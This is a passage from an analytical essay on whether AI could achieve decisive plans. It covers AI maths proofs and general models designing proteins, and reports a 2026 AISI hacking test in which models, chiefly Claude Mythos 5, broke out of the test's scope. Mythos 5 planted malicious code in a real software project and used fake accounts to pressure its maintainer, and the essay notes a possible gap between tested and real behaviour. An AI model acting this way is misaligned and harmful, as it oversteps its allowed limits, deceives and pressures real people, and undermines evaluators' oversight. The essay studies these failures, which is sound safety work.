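With no failures, the 95 percent upper confidence limit on the failure rate is 95 percent after one success, 26 percent after ten and 3 percent after a hundred. AI's successes in mathematics keep growing in number. For example, Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* reports that in September 2026 an OpenAI model proved that the Navier–Stokes equations for the motion of fluids can break down. AI has had no successes with decisive plans, and its successes at proofs can't simply be counted as if they were.

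### From AlphaFold to general models that design proteins

Biology is closer to the nanomachines in Yudkowsky's example. When he and Ngo talked in 2021, AlphaFold 2, a narrow system from DeepMind, had recently become very good at predicting the shapes proteins fold into. Ngo asked what separates that problem from designing nanotechnology that assembles itself into a computer. Yudkowsky thought the answer might be central to their disagreement. He said that if designing nanomachines took no new kind of thinking, people could perhaps do it safely with AlphaFold 3.

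He didn't expect a narrow AI nanoengineer, built from shallow patterns and unaware of the people around it, to work, though he considered it one of the more plausible miracles he could name in advance. He expected any alignment method that worked to consist mostly of keeping the AI from thinking about dangerous topics it didn't need.

Developers have since moved toward models that know about nearly everything. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*, from November 2026, describes general models that design proteins by reasoning and writing code. In one example, the task was to design a small protein that attaches to IL-7Rα, part of a receptor in the immune system. The model proposed a way the two proteins might fit together, then wrote and ran code to explore which shapes and building blocks would support it. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *OpenAI称GPT-6可独立设计蛋白质结构，实验成功率仍落后于专用模型*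 (2026), gives the laboratory results:

| What the model designed | Tested | Attached to the target | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| New small proteins for five targets | 322 | 35 | 10.9% |
| New binding loops for six nanobodies (very small antibodies) | 182 | 128 | 70% |
| New sequences for parts of five medical antibodies | 272 | 179 | 66% |

For the small proteins, specialised models still supplied the amino acid sequences and selected the candidates for testing. The original paper on RFdiffusion, a specialised design model, reported a success rate of 19 percent, though in a different experiment. On a computer benchmark for building proteins around a required feature, OpenAI's newest internal model scored 43.7 percent and RFdiffusion scored 27.8 percent. GPT-6.2, which was used for the small proteins, scored slightly below RFdiffusion.

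A laboratory that wants a new protein can still get good results from a narrow tool with no information about politics or computer security. This is encouraging for Drexler's services and for anyone hoping for Yudkowsky's miracle. But if general models keep improving, the narrow tool's advantage will disappear, and fewer people will have a practical reason to use it.

Protein design also goes further into the real world than mathematics does. The model had to form hypotheses about how molecules behave, and people had to run experiments to find out whether it was right. What kept this fairly safe was that the experiments were small and the question was simple. A protein either attached to its target or it didn't, and a bad design mostly wasted some laboratory time. (A good design could still be dangerous in the wrong hands, which is Nielsen's worry.)

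A machine that spreads through the open air and melts only GPUs would need more than proteins that bind to a target. It would need many parts that work together. At a success rate of 10.9 percent each, the chance that ten new parts all work the first time is about one in four billion. If the laboratory can test each part separately, it needs only about 92 attempts on average to get all ten. But nobody can perfect the finished machine by trial and error, because each trial would mean releasing it into the open air. A general model that is good at designing parts may therefore still be far from producing a plan that works on its first real use.

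### A hacking test that reached real people

In July 2026, a test by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) went wrong. The models had to find a protected piece of data, called a flag, on a simulated computer network, and the task was supposed to stay inside that simulation. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), AISI had deliberately left internet access on, which was then its normal practice, and the usual safeguards against hacking were off.

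On 28 July AISI's security staff noticed data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Identities* (2026) reports that AISI then reviewed 122 runs of the challenge. In ten of them, a model had taken unauthorised actions against real people or organisations. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

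In the worst case, Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack, which means planting malicious code in software that other people will install (AISI, 2026). It submitted the code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer didn't accept it, and AISI found no evidence of harm to anyone.

This case matches the car analogy almost exactly. The simulated network was the red car and the real software project was the blue one, and attacking either takes the same skills. No one could have expected Mythos 5 to be good at attacking the simulated network but incapable of attacking the real project. Its developers were relying on it to stay within the limits of the test, and by Anthropic's count it went beyond them in nine of its 43 runs.

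The hacking test had a precise goal, since a flag is as easy to check as a proof, but that didn't keep the model on a safe route. For the Riemann hypothesis, there was no finished proof to steal from somebody else's computer, and the checkers had blocked the obvious ways to cheat. The hacking test offered many routes, some of which involved strangers. The task wasn't isolated, although it looked that way on paper, because there was an internet connection. People sorting tasks into safe and dangerous therefore have to consider what the system can reach as well as what they have asked it to do.

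Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, repeated the test in simulations to find out why the model had done this. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were part of the simulation. It also often attacked in situations where, if the researchers asked it directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar problems in models from other companies, but they were especially prominent in Mythos 5.

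The original runs are also a rough version of the substitution test, since the goal stayed the same while the models changed. If Anthropic's 43 runs are among the 122 that AISI reviewed, Mythos 5 took unauthorised action in 21 percent of its runs and all the other models together in about 1 percent of theirs. That difference counts against the idea that the work alone determines the danger. But a weaker model might have behaved better only because it couldn't think of the attack or carry it out.

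The attack was far from a decisive plan. It was meant to win a test, and one careful maintainer was enough to stop it. But the maintainer was the kind of obstacle Soares has in mind, a person who can say no, and the model responded by looking for a way around that person. An AI trying to stop every rival AI project would face many more such people and have much stronger reasons to get past them.

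Newer models behaved better in tests of the same scenario. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether this is because of better training or greater awareness of being tested. If it is awareness, the good behaviour may not carry over to real work. Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model says it believes the situation is simulated. A laboratory preparing a decisive plan would have a harder problem, because it could rehearse only in simulation, and a capable planner might be able to tell when the real attempt had begun.
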